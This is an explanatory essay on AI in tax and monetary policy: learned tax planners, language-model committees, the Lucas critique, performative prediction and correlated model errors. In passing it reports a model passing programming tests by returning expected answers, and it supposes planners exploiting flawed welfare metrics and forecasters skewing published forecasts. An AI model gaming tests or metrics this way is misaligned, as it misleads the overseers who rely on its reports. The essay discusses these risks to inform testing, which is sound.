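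Whether an economist judges a policy stable can also depend on how the simulated households learn. An older theory, in which households update their forecasts with simple statistics, predicts that they can learn to behave optimally under only two of the four combinations of monetary and fiscal policy that the researchers studied. The AI household learned to do so under all four.

### Tax schedules and the workers who learned to avoid them

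*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which both the workers and the policymaker learn. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, and some earn more per house than others. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the policymaker sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers.

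In training, the workers learn how to earn and trade under the taxes they face, while the planner learns which taxes lead to a good result once the workers have responded. If both start untrained, each adapts to the other's mistakes. The researchers therefore phased in the utility penalty for working and then taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

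In one version, the planner's reward was equality multiplied by productivity. Raising taxes from zero increased equality but reduced productivity. The planner's tax schedule scored higher than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates according to how strongly incomes respond to them. The margin was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. In a much simpler economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes, which is good evidence that the method works.

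The formula fell behind in the richer economy because it treats workers as independent. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The gatherers then earned less, although the higher rate did not apply to them.

Multiplying equality by productivity also means that a 1 per cent gain in one offsets a 1 per cent loss in the other. This is as much a political choice as the weight on output in a central bank's loss function, and it affects which policy ranks higher. By this measure, a schedule modelled on US federal taxes often scored higher than the Saez formula. When the researchers instead averaged the workers' utility, with more weight on low earners, the formula always scored higher than the US schedule.

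The workers learned to game the taxes as well. The planner set its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins a year, and much lower rates just above. High earners responded by shifting work and income from one year to another. A simplified example taxes income between 40 and 160 coins at 60 per cent and all other income at 10 per cent. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. A worker who earns all 320 coins in one year and nothing in the next pays only 92.

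Nobody programmed the workers to bunch their income, and they did not do it under the US-style schedule, where rates rise with income and bunching does not reduce their tax. The planner's taxes scored best despite the avoidance. However, the workers could avoid tax only in ways the simulation allowed. They had no companies, accountants or foreign bank accounts, so the result does not show how the planner's schedule would perform with real taxpayers.

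Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use in real policy. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declined to endorse using its learned policies for "actual policymaking".

### Language models that set taxes and interest rates

A language model can play the policymaker without special training. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, to simulate both a tax planner and 100 workers with written biographies. The planner proposed changes to the seven US tax brackets, then revised them based on how welfare changed. By the researchers' measure, its final schedule raised welfare 93 per cent above its level under actual US rates. A systematic search starting from the planner's solution raised it 114 per cent above that level.

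The result depended on two sentences in the planner's instructions. The first was an instruction to try a variety of tax rates, and the second was to settle on the best it had found. With both, the planner reached 84.9 per cent of the best welfare level the researchers knew of. Without the first it reached 77.9 per cent, and without the second 63.0 per cent. Neither sentence changed the planner's goal, so an auditor who checked only the goal would have missed the cause of these differences. A larger model might be less sensitive to such wording, but Karten and colleagues tested only this model.

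The welfare measure also has a flaw that a planner could exploit. It divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income, to give the poor more weight, and adds up the results. Because taxes affect how much people earn, a tax change can raise the score while making a worker worse off. For example, a worker with a utility of 10 and a pre-tax income of 50 adds 0.2 to the total. If a tax change leads this worker to earn only 25, and utility falls to 8, the contribution rises to 0.32. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the experiment, so there is little sign that the planner exploited this flaw, but a more capable optimiser might.

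Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility.

The reward used to train an AI policymaker can penalise sensible policy. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) connected a language model to six structural models so that it could learn from the simulated effects of its decisions. They have not yet reported how well the trained model performs, but they checked the reward using actions chosen by hand. In a simulated recession, a small cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. They point to the reward's short horizon, which may end before the benefits of a cut arrive. An agent trained on this reward could learn to do nothing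 in a recession.

Interest-rate simulations can also test how language models respond to political pressure. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, gave twelve copies of GPT-4o the profiles of Federal Reserve officials and had them debate and vote. The simulated committee matched the direction of the real decision at 91 per cent of 218 meetings. When the president privately demanded a particular interest rate from the chair, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision did not change. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' preferred rates moved by about a tenth of the requested change.

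Such a shift would be hard to see in an AI adviser, because the demand could reach the model through the news stories in its briefing. A central bank could test for it by giving the model the same briefing with and without those stories.

Changing the members' profiles had a much larger effect than changing the committee's formal mandate. In a scenario with high inflation and weak growth, replacing four of the twelve members with historical hawks (officials known for favouring high interest rates) changed the year-end rate by 1.68 percentage points. A bank that gives an AI adviser the correct mandate could therefore still get the wrong policy because of how someone described the adviser's character.

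Personas seem to have much less effect on forecasts. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) gave language models a variety of expert personas and found that their economic forecasts were much closer together than those of human experts. So a panel of AI advisers might disagree about the interest rate while sharing nearly the same view of the economy. Debate may not make the panel more accurate either. Kazinnik and Sinclair found that discussion made their simulated members agree more often, but a mechanical average of their individual views was just as accurate.

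Language models can also satisfy the letter of a task but miss its intent outside simulated economies. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing code that returned the expected answers instead of solving the problem. How often a model does this depends on the task and on how easily it can access the test or metric used to judge it, so a rate from programming is a poor guide to budget work. A finance ministry could test for this in budget work by giving a model budgets that cannot honestly meet the fiscal rule and counting how often it reports that they fail.

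### What carries over to a real economy

Every simulated economy is wrong somewhere, and training rewards whatever raises the score, including the use of those errors. The agent does not have to be devious, because choosing the best of many rules is enough. Suppose a rule's measured gain is its real gain plus an amount that comes from errors in the model. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, then for the winning rule

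expected real gain = measured gain × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the real gains across all the rules and E is the variance of the part due to errors. If the two are equal, half the measured gain disappears outside the simulation. If E is four times V, only a fifth remains. For the 45.5 per cent improvement in the neural-network economy, that would leave about 23 or 9 per cent. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the best linear rule's poor showing in the 11 other models suggests that errors accounted for a good deal of its success. Searching through more rules raises the winner's measured gain, and the expected shortfall grows with it.

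Problems found in a simulation are more likely to carry over to a real economy than benefits are. If a few simple learning agents can find a way to lower their taxes, real taxpayers with more options probably can too. There is no similar reason to expect the 12 per cent gain in *The AI Economist* to carry over, because it depends on details of the simulation such as how quickly wood grows back.

Central banks already use structural models that they know to be wrong, and the learned rule that did well in the 11 models is hardly more complicated than the Taylor rule. It has four coefficients and a constant, so a bank could publish it in one line. A central bank could reasonably use reinforcement learning to propose such rules and then test them in models that the agent was not trained on. But if staff test hundreds of rules and keep the one with the best results, they are in effect training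 on the test models too, so they would need to hold back at least one model until they had chosen a rule.

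## How advice changes the economy it describes: the Lucas critique and feedback

Most of the simulated economies above used fixed equations to represent the public. Real households and firms guess what the central bank or the finance ministry will do next and change their plans accordingly. Relationships that held in past data can then break down, so an AI model trained on those data may forecast well for years and still give bad advice about a new policy.

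### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas made in 1976, is that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the policy. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticized the large statistical models of the time. Most of them contained a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and economists were using them to argue that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

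Suppose that

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own products. For many years people have expected 2 per cent inflation, while actual inflation has moved between 1 and 3 per cent. Since expected inflation never changed in those years, a model trained on them learns a simpler formula:

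output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The model fits the past data perfectly. Asked how to raise output by 1 per cent, it recommends 4 per cent inflation, because 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. This works at first, but once people expect 4 per cent inflation, the output gap is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0, and the country has higher inflation with no extra output.

If expectations close half the distance to actual inflation each year, the extra output is 1 per cent in the first year, 0.5 in the second, 0.25 in the third and so on, for a total of 2 per cent of one year's output. Bringing inflation back to 2 per cent would reduce output by the same total, because people would go on expecting higher inflation for a while.

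Retraining the model on enough new data changes the constant in its formula from −1 to −2 and makes its forecasts accurate again, but it does not fix the model's advice. If policymakers again ask for an extra 1 per cent of output, the model now recommends 6 per cent inflation. Forecasters in the 1970s made the same correction by hand, adjusting a constant whenever their recent errors had all gone in one direction. Lucas thought this was sensible forecasting and objected only to treating accurate forecasts as evidence of what a new policy would do.

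The 0.5 can change too. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of their product rise has to guess how much of the rise is general inflation. If general and product-specific price changes have the same variance, sellers attribute half of any unexpected rise to stronger demand for their product. If erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, they attribute only a quarter to stronger demand, and the 0.5 falls to 0.25.

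The live records of the ECB and the Czech National Bank therefore support using their forests to forecast under the policies those banks normally follow, but not under a different policy. A language model could explain the Lucas critique, since its training text includes decades of textbooks, but its estimates might still not account for it. Staff could check by asking for the effect of the same rate rise twice, once as a surprise and once as part of a lasting, announced change. If the two estimates are the same, the model probably hasn't accounted for expectations.

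### A temporary tax credit

Lucas applied the same argument to fiscal policy, using the example of the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of new machines from its tax bill. The best estimates of the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every change in the credit as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary, and it works because firms hurry to buy machines before it ends.

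Lucas compared a permanent investment tax credit with a temporary one that is off for five years on average and then on for one. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, switching on the temporary credit had about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one on the stock of machines firms wanted. He expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, because the calculation assumed that firms could adjust fully within a year.

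Suppose firms invest 100 billion a year and a permanent 10 per cent investment tax credit would raise this to 102 billion. A model trained on permanent credits would predict an annual cost of 10.2 billion. If the government offers the credit for only one year and investment rises by 4.5 times as much, firms invest 109 billion and the credit costs 10.9 billion. The model would also fail to predict the slump in investment afterwards, when firms already have the machines they would otherwise have bought.

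Old estimates can fail as soon as a policy changes, because people don't always adjust slowly. Lucas gave the example of a temporary income tax surcharge. Households that know the surcharge will end pay part of it out of savings, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately.

Lucas was more hopeful about predicting the effects of policies that follow a stable rule the public understands, because economists can then work out how people will respond. This counts against an AI adviser whose recommendations follow no pattern that officials can describe. Households and firms would have to guess at the policy, and their guesses would be hard to predict for any model, including the adviser.

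### A warning signal that disappears from the data

Successful policy can also remove the evidence for itself. Suppose that

inflation gap = 0.8s − 0.4i

where the inflation gap is the distance of inflation from its target, s is 1 when a warning signal appears (such as a jump in import prices) and 0 otherwise, and i is the rise in the interest rate in percentage points. The central bank knows this and raises the rate by 2 points whenever the signal appears. The gap is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, the same as when there is no signal.

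A model trained on this record shows no link between inflation and either import prices or interest rates. Its forecast of a zero gap is right every time, as long as the bank keeps responding to the signal. But if the committee leaves the rate alone because of the forecast (i = 0) the next time import prices jump, inflation overshoots by 0.8 points.

A longer record of the same policy would not help separate the two effects. With i always equal to 2s, effects of 0.8 and −0.4 fit the data as well as effects of 2 and −1, or of 0 and 0. To tell these apart, economists need occasions when the bank responded differently, for example by raising the rate only 1 point and letting inflation overshoot by 0.4, but a consistent bank provides few of them. A structural model can instead use knowledge from other sources, such as how import costs feed into shop prices, but it is then only as reliable as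 that knowledge.

Real central banks do not offset shocks so exactly, which makes the problem less obvious. If the bank usually raises the rate by 1.5 points, the gap after a warning is 0.2, and the model estimates only a quarter of the true effect. If the bank overreacts with 2.5 points, the gap is −0.2, and the model predicts low inflation when import prices rise. ECB staff chose their forest's indicators partly using economic theory, so they would not drop a useful indicator just because it had stopped predicting inflation, but the trees would rarely use it.

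### Steering by other people's forecasts

A central bank that cannot see the warning signal might rely on private forecasters who can. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines what happens when the bank uses private forecasts to guide its decisions.

Suppose the bank promises to adjust its interest rate until private forecasters expect inflation to be exactly on target. If they believe the promise, they forecast 2 per cent whether or not the signal has appeared. Their forecasts then contain no information about the signal, so the bank does not know when to raise the rate. Inflation misses the target, and the forecasters were wrong to believe the promise. Bernanke and Woodford showed that this kind of strict targeting is usually inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people act on the best forecasts they can make from their information.

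The bank could instead raise the rate by k points for each point that forecast inflation is above the target. In the example, forecasters who understand this rule will predict a gap of 0.8 / (1 + 0.4k) after a warning. The last column shows how far the interest rate moves if the survey of forecasters is off by 0.05 points.

| Response (k) | Forecast gap after a warning | Rise in the interest rate | Effect of a 0.05-point survey error |
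|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.95 | 5.0 |

A stronger response brings inflation closer to target, but the bank must then react to ever smaller movements in the survey, until a rounding error can move the interest rate by several points. In a fuller model with slowly adjusting prices, Bernanke and Woodford also found that policies close to strict targeting were likely to work badly. Other forecast-based rules had the problem that they could allow more than one set of expectations to be consistent with the same economy. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may be informative but that a central bank ultimately needs an explicit structural model.

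The problem does not arise in the same way when a bank sets policy using its own structural forecast. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand build projections around the way they intend to set interest rates. The staff feed the warning signal into the model, calculate inflation for each possible rate and look for one that brings the forecast to target. According to a blog post by the economist Woolsey (2011), Bernanke and Woodford had little objection to a proposal of this kind.

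Like a private forecast, a machine-learning forecast made inside the bank has the bank's usual response built in, because the model trained on years when the bank was responding to events. A forecast of 2 per cent then means that inflation will probably be on target if the bank acts as it normally does, which may include raising the rate next month. Market prices also reflect what traders expect the bank to do, so the bank should not treat agreement between the market and the model as a reason to leave the rate unchanged. Staff could reduce the confusion by stating next to every forecast what it assumes about interest rates.

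### What a public forecast does to private knowledge

A central bank can also change the economy by publishing a forecast. A shop owner setting prices considers both costs and what competitors will charge, and the competitors have read the same forecast.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled this with people who each have a private estimate of the state of the economy and who all see one public estimate. Everyone wants to act in line with the true state, with weight 1 − r, and in line with everyone else, with weight r. If p is the precision of the public estimate and q the precision of a private one (precision is one divided by the variance of the error), then

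weight on the public estimate = p / (p + (1 − r) × q)

When the two estimates are equally precise and people do not care about matching others, they weight the estimates equally, which makes the best use of both. At r = 0.75, they put a weight of 0.8 on the public estimate. This is sensible for each person, because the public estimate is the better guide to what others will do, but an error in it now pushes everyone in the same direction.

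In the table, r = 0.75 and the precision of private estimates is 1. The last column shows the average squared distance between people's actions and the true state.

| Precision of the public estimate | Weight that would be most accurate | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing published) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
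| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

A poor public estimate can therefore be worse than none. In general, making it slightly more precise does harm when

p / q < (2r − 1) × (1 − r)

Many readers took this as an argument for central banks to publish less. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that the right-hand side is never more than one eighth. More precision therefore helps unless the public estimate is less than an eighth as precise as a typical private one. A central bank's estimate seems unlikely to be that imprecise, because the bank spends far more on analysing the economy than any individual does. He also noted that publishing is better than silence if the two estimates are equally precise, as the table shows.

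In their reply in the same journal, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both points but added two of their own. First, when people care almost entirely about matching one another (r = 0.95), the public estimate needs nine tenths of the precision of a private one before publishing it is better than withholding it. Second, the original model assumed that public and private errors were independent. In an example where the central bank and the public shared a mistaken belief, publishing an estimate that was twice as precise could leave people further from the truth, with an average squared error of 0.39 instead of 0.35. Svensson had worked through the same example with a bank less exposed to the shared mistake, and found that publishing its best estimate helped.

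On this evidence, a central bank with an accurate AI forecast should usually publish it. The greater concern is that firms might then stop making their own forecasts. Morris and Shin noted that people who make less use of private information have less reason to acquire it. If the precision of private estimates in the table fell from 1 to 0.25 while the precision of the public estimate stayed at 1, the average squared error would rise from 0.68 to 0.90.

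The central bank would also lose information. Morris and colleagues warned that the better a bank becomes at shaping the market's beliefs, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" when it looks to the market for guidance. If the businesses that the RBA talks to have based their plans on its forecast, the AI tool that analyses those conversations will partly repeat that forecast, and this will look like independent confirmation to the people who wrote it.

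### When retraining settles down

Institutions usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

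Retraining can go wrong in the example of the warning signal. Let w be the inflation gap that the model predicts after a warning, before any rate rise, and suppose that the central bank always raises the rate by just enough to offset it. The actual gap is then 0.8 − w. If staff retrain the model on the latest outcome alone,

new w = 0.8 − old w

If the model starts with the correct figure of 0.8, the bank acts on the prediction and prevents the inflation. Retraining on that outcome changes the prediction to 0, so the bank does nothing after the next warning and inflation overshoots by 0.8. Retraining again returns the prediction to 0.8, and the cycle repeats forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the predictions alternate between 1 and 0.

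If the bank offsets only half of the predicted gap, the actual gap is 0.8 − 0.5w. The predictions then run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and settle at about 0.53. The general condition for settling is

ε < γ / β

where ε (epsilon) limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The training loss is the score that training tries to minimise. γ (gamma) measures how sharply this loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. In words, retraining settles if the economy responds weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. With squared errors, γ and β are both 2 in the example, so ε has to be below 1. It is exactly 1 when the bank offsets the whole predicted gap and 0.5 when it offsets half.

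The guarantee generally does not cover neural networks, including language models. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, the guarantee no longer holds if any of its three assumptions fails. One assumption is that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum, which is generally not true of a neural network's loss when it is measured in terms of the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the problem in terms of the network's predictions. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) covers several models retrained at the same time, as would happen if many institutions forecast the same economy.

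Central banks keep old months in the training data, which gives them some protection. If the model in the full-offset example trained on its whole history, each new outcome would move the prediction less, and the prediction would drift towards 0.4 instead of alternating. But the policy would still be bad. After every warning, the model would predict a gap of 0.4, the bank would offset 0.4, and inflation would overshoot by the remaining 0.4. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the forecast would match the outcome.

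Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which retraining no longer changes, from an optimal one, which has the smallest error when its influence on the outcome is taken into account. In one of their examples, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model correctly predicts a 72.2 per cent probability of heads. The optimal model predicts 75 per cent when the true probability is 72.5 per cent. This slight exaggeration reduces the model's overall error because it makes the coin more predictable. Ordinary retraining does not take this effect into account, but a reinforcement learning system rewarded for accurate published forecasts could learn to exploit it.

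The theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. Lucas gave reasons to doubt this, since people who have learned how a central bank uses its forecasts may respond differently the next time. Perdomo and colleagues tested their method on simulated loan applicants, so their results do not show how large ε would be for an inflation forecast.

### How much the critique matters in practice

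Most interest-rate decisions are small and resemble earlier ones, so they give the public little reason to think policy has changed. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, used this to work out when an ordinary statistical model is still useful for policy advice. In their theoretical economy, the central bank switches at random between low and high money growth. People cannot see which policy is in force, so they infer it from the bank's actions. An action by the bank has a direct effect, and may have a further effect if it convinces people that the bank has switched.

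To judge whether a policy change is likely to alter people's beliefs, Leeper and Zha divide its predicted direct effect by the usual variation in such effects. A result well below 2 means the change looks like normal policy. Suppose a central bank's quarterly surprises have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, and a surprise of a given size has the same effect on output at the end of two years whichever quarter it occurs in. A single surprise of 0.5 points scores 0.7. Eight quarterly surprises of 0.2 points, all in the same direction, score 2.3. A small deviation that persists is therefore more likely to change people's beliefs than a large, brief one.

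In US data, many of the changes that the Federal Reserve routinely considered passed the test. This supports using AI to compare a quarter-point rise with no change, provided that the model has correctly separated the effect of interest rates from the events that prompted rate changes. The result is less reassuring for an AI system whose goal is slightly wrong. For example, a system that puts too little weight on output would push the rate in the same direction after every energy shock, and people eventually notice small, persistent deviations of this kind.

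Economists testing the Lucas critique against real data have often found little support for it. Neil Ericsson and John Irons found hardly any when they reviewed the evidence in 1995. Keynesian economists who had studied the 1970s mostly attributed the simultaneous rise in inflation and unemployment to other causes. However, Jesper Lindé showed in 2001 that a standard test can easily miss the effect Lucas described in samples of realistic size.

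The worked case suggests why the tests could miss a real effect. If expected inflation rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the constant in the model's formula would shift by 0.25 points. With 20 quarters of data on each side of the change and random variation in output of 1.5 points, the margin of error on that shift would be about 0.9 points. Failing to detect such a small effect is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The tests do give some reason to doubt that expectations shift dramatically whenever policy changes a little.

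A bank that replaces its forest with a structural model still relies on fragile assumptions, because structural models also have unstable parameters. According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon argued that the method Lucas recommended is open to his own critique. The method compares one permanent policy with another, but people who have seen policy change before will expect it to change again, and a model that leaves this out misjudges their behaviour. The Czech National Bank's structural model failed in 2022 for a more ordinary reason, because it missed companies' shift towards borrowing in euros.

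Some recent research combines the two approaches. Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, estimated a structural model on early data, used it to generate millions of artificial economic histories, and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on a mixture of artificial and real data. In forecasting, the transformer did about as well as a conventional statistical model or better, and it gained most when artificial data made up a large part of the mixture. To prepare a transformer for the Lucas critique, researchers could include artificial histories with many different interest-rate policies, so that the training data showed people's behaviour changing with the policy. The transformer's advice would then depend on the structural model's account of how people adjust. The language model that Dubey and colleagues connected to six structural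 models also depends on such accounts, although researchers can at least see where the six differ.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) proposes measuring how well a model carries over to new settings. A central bank could test this by training a model only on years before a major policy change, such as the adoption of an inflation target, and measuring its errors in the years after. The usual tests, which add one month of data at a time, mix the few months in which behaviour changed with many in which it did not.

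### The AI investment boom as a structural break

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to policy. Lucas noted that new technology shifts the parameters of economic models. Economists call a lasting shift a structural break, and the AI investment boom may be causing one. At the ECB's annual conference in summer 2026, Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management estimated that capital spending on AI had added one percentage point to US GDP, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

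A forecasting model trained on older data might treat the AI boom as an ordinary surge in spending, which tends to raise inflation. *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026) explains why the effect on inflation could go either way. Households that expect AI to make them richer may spend more now and push prices up before production increases, while those that fear for their jobs may save more. Data centres raise the demand for electricity, which adds to inflation until supply catches up. Spending may grow less if most of the gains go to owners of capital rather than workers.

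The disagreement extends to the natural interest rate, which Lane expects optimism about AI to raise and uncertainty to hold down. If inflation is at its 2 per cent target and AI investment has raised output by 1 per cent, the Taylor rule gives four different policy rates when the natural rate replaces its fixed real rate of 2 per cent.

| Interpretation of the boom | Natural rate | Output gap | Prescribed interest rate |
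|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surge in spending | 2.0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Surge in spending, with optimism about future income | 2.5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Economy can now sustain the extra output | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Economy can sustain it, but worried households save more | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The prescribed rates differ by 1.5 points although inflation and output are the same in every row. A model trained before the boom would tend towards the first row, because that is what a rise in investment usually meant in its data. Yoshimori (2026) similarly argues in *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* that AI makes it harder to tell temporary fluctuations from structural change.

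Past recessions may also be a poor guide to the next one. Lane warned that companies able to replace workers with AI might cut more jobs in a downturn than they used to. A model that had learned the old relation between output and employment would then underestimate the rise in unemployment, and the committee might cut interest rates too late.

The boom may also be unusually sensitive to official forecasts. According to Lane, companies that adopt AI gain more when other sectors are adopting it too, and optimism can attract the finance that makes it come true. A loss of confidence could have the opposite effect and cause a crash. People therefore have strong reasons to match what others do. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found that in such conditions people respond more strongly to public information and the economy becomes more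 volatile. If a central bank published an AI system's optimistic productivity forecast, it could encourage investment that then seemed to confirm the forecast.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. The BIS compared the boom with earlier investment manias, and Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem told the conference that the internet had turned out better than anyone imagined but had still produced the dotcom bubble. A model trained on a few such episodes has little data to learn from, and none of them involved a technology that could also do the forecaster's work.

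Lane recommended a data-dependent approach, in which the central bank adjusts as evidence comes in. Retraining models on new data fits that advice, but some of the evidence will take years to arrive. AI might raise productivity to a higher level and then stop adding to growth, or it might speed up innovation and raise growth permanently. The two paths can look alike until the point where growth would slow on the first. Until then, staff can run their forecasts under each assumption and show the committee how much the recommended interest rate differs.

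## Many institutions relying on similar models: theory and measurements of shared error

If ten institutions forecast 2 per cent inflation, a rate-setting committee will probably feel more confident than if only its own staff did. How much more confident it should be depends on why the ten agree. They may have used the same data, just as everyone who forecasts US growth starts from the same official figures. They may have used the same model, or models from the same supplier. Or some may have copied others, as economists do when they move an unusual forecast closer to the consensus.

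AI increases agreement among institutions mainly through shared models. Two institutions that once relied on separate teams of economists can now put the same question to the same language model. AI may also make their data more alike, because developers train language models on much of the same text. It makes copying easier too, because a model with web search can find other people's forecasts.

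### How much another forecast adds

Averaging several forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel. For N equally good forecasts without systematic bias,

variance of the average's error = variance of one forecast's error × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

where r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The formula comes from squaring the average error. The square contains N terms for the forecasters' own squared errors and N(N − 1) products of two different forecasters' errors, each of which is on average r times as large. Dividing the total by N² gives the formula.

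| Correlation (r) | Variance left with 5 forecasters | With 20 | With 100 | Independent forecasts that 20 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 20 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 43% | 41% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 80% | 1.2 |

The remaining variance never falls below r, no matter how many forecasters are added. At r = 0.6, most of the possible reduction comes from the first five forecasters.

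The correlations between professional economists' forecast errors already fall in the lower half of this table. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly forecasts since 1968, to estimate correlations of 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation errors and 0.80 to 0.84 for growth errors, depending on the forecast horizon. They also proved that the formula still holds for a typical group of forecasters who differ in accuracy, as long as it uses the average variance and the average covariance.

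Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they share few mistakes, because events that nobody could foresee affect all their forecasts. Suppose that half of each forecaster's error variance comes from such surprises, a tenth from mistakes that all forecasters share and four tenths from individual mistakes. The correlation is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and averaging the forecasts can reduce only the error from individual mistakes. If all 20 forecasters adopt one model that is as accurate as they were, their individual mistakes become shared ones. The correlation rises to 1, and the average forecast's error variance rises from 62 to 100 per cent of a single forecast's, although no institution's forecast has become less accurate.

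### When a better tool makes a group worse off

Researchers call heavy reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. The usual worry is that all the model's users will fail together after an unexpected shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use a common tool that is more accurate. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the tool does so 60 per cent of the time. Using the Mallows model of ranking errors, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan considered, the average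 value of a firm's hire is as follows. (Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for a firm and 0.46 times as likely for the tool.)

| | Other firm makes its own ranking | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the tool | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the tool, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if neither did. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, so it repeats any mistake in the ranking. With a separate ranking, it would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh.

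The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and a much more accurate tool would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. A shared system can also combine many models. In simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), firms did best when they all used one such system, slightly worse when each used a different model, and worst when they all used a single model.

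If central banks all adopt the same forecasting tool, each bank's forecast can become more accurate while the average of their forecasts becomes less accurate. Suppose 20 institutions each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of 0.62. If they all switch to a tool with an error variance of 0.8, each forecast's error variance falls by a fifth, but that of the average rises to 0.8 because they all make the same error. The average improves only if the tool cuts each institution's error variance by more than 38 per cent.

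This matters most where many institutions contribute to one decision, as national central banks do in the euro area. A central bank that sets interest rates for one country using only its own forecast benefits from the better tool, unless other countries' mistakes affect it through trade and finance. For example, if 20 central banks all set rates too high in the same year, demand for exports falls everywhere at once.

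### How often language models make the same mistakes

The largest measurement is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which reports how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

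Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. An institution that replaces an older model with a better one may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will match other institutions' mistakes.

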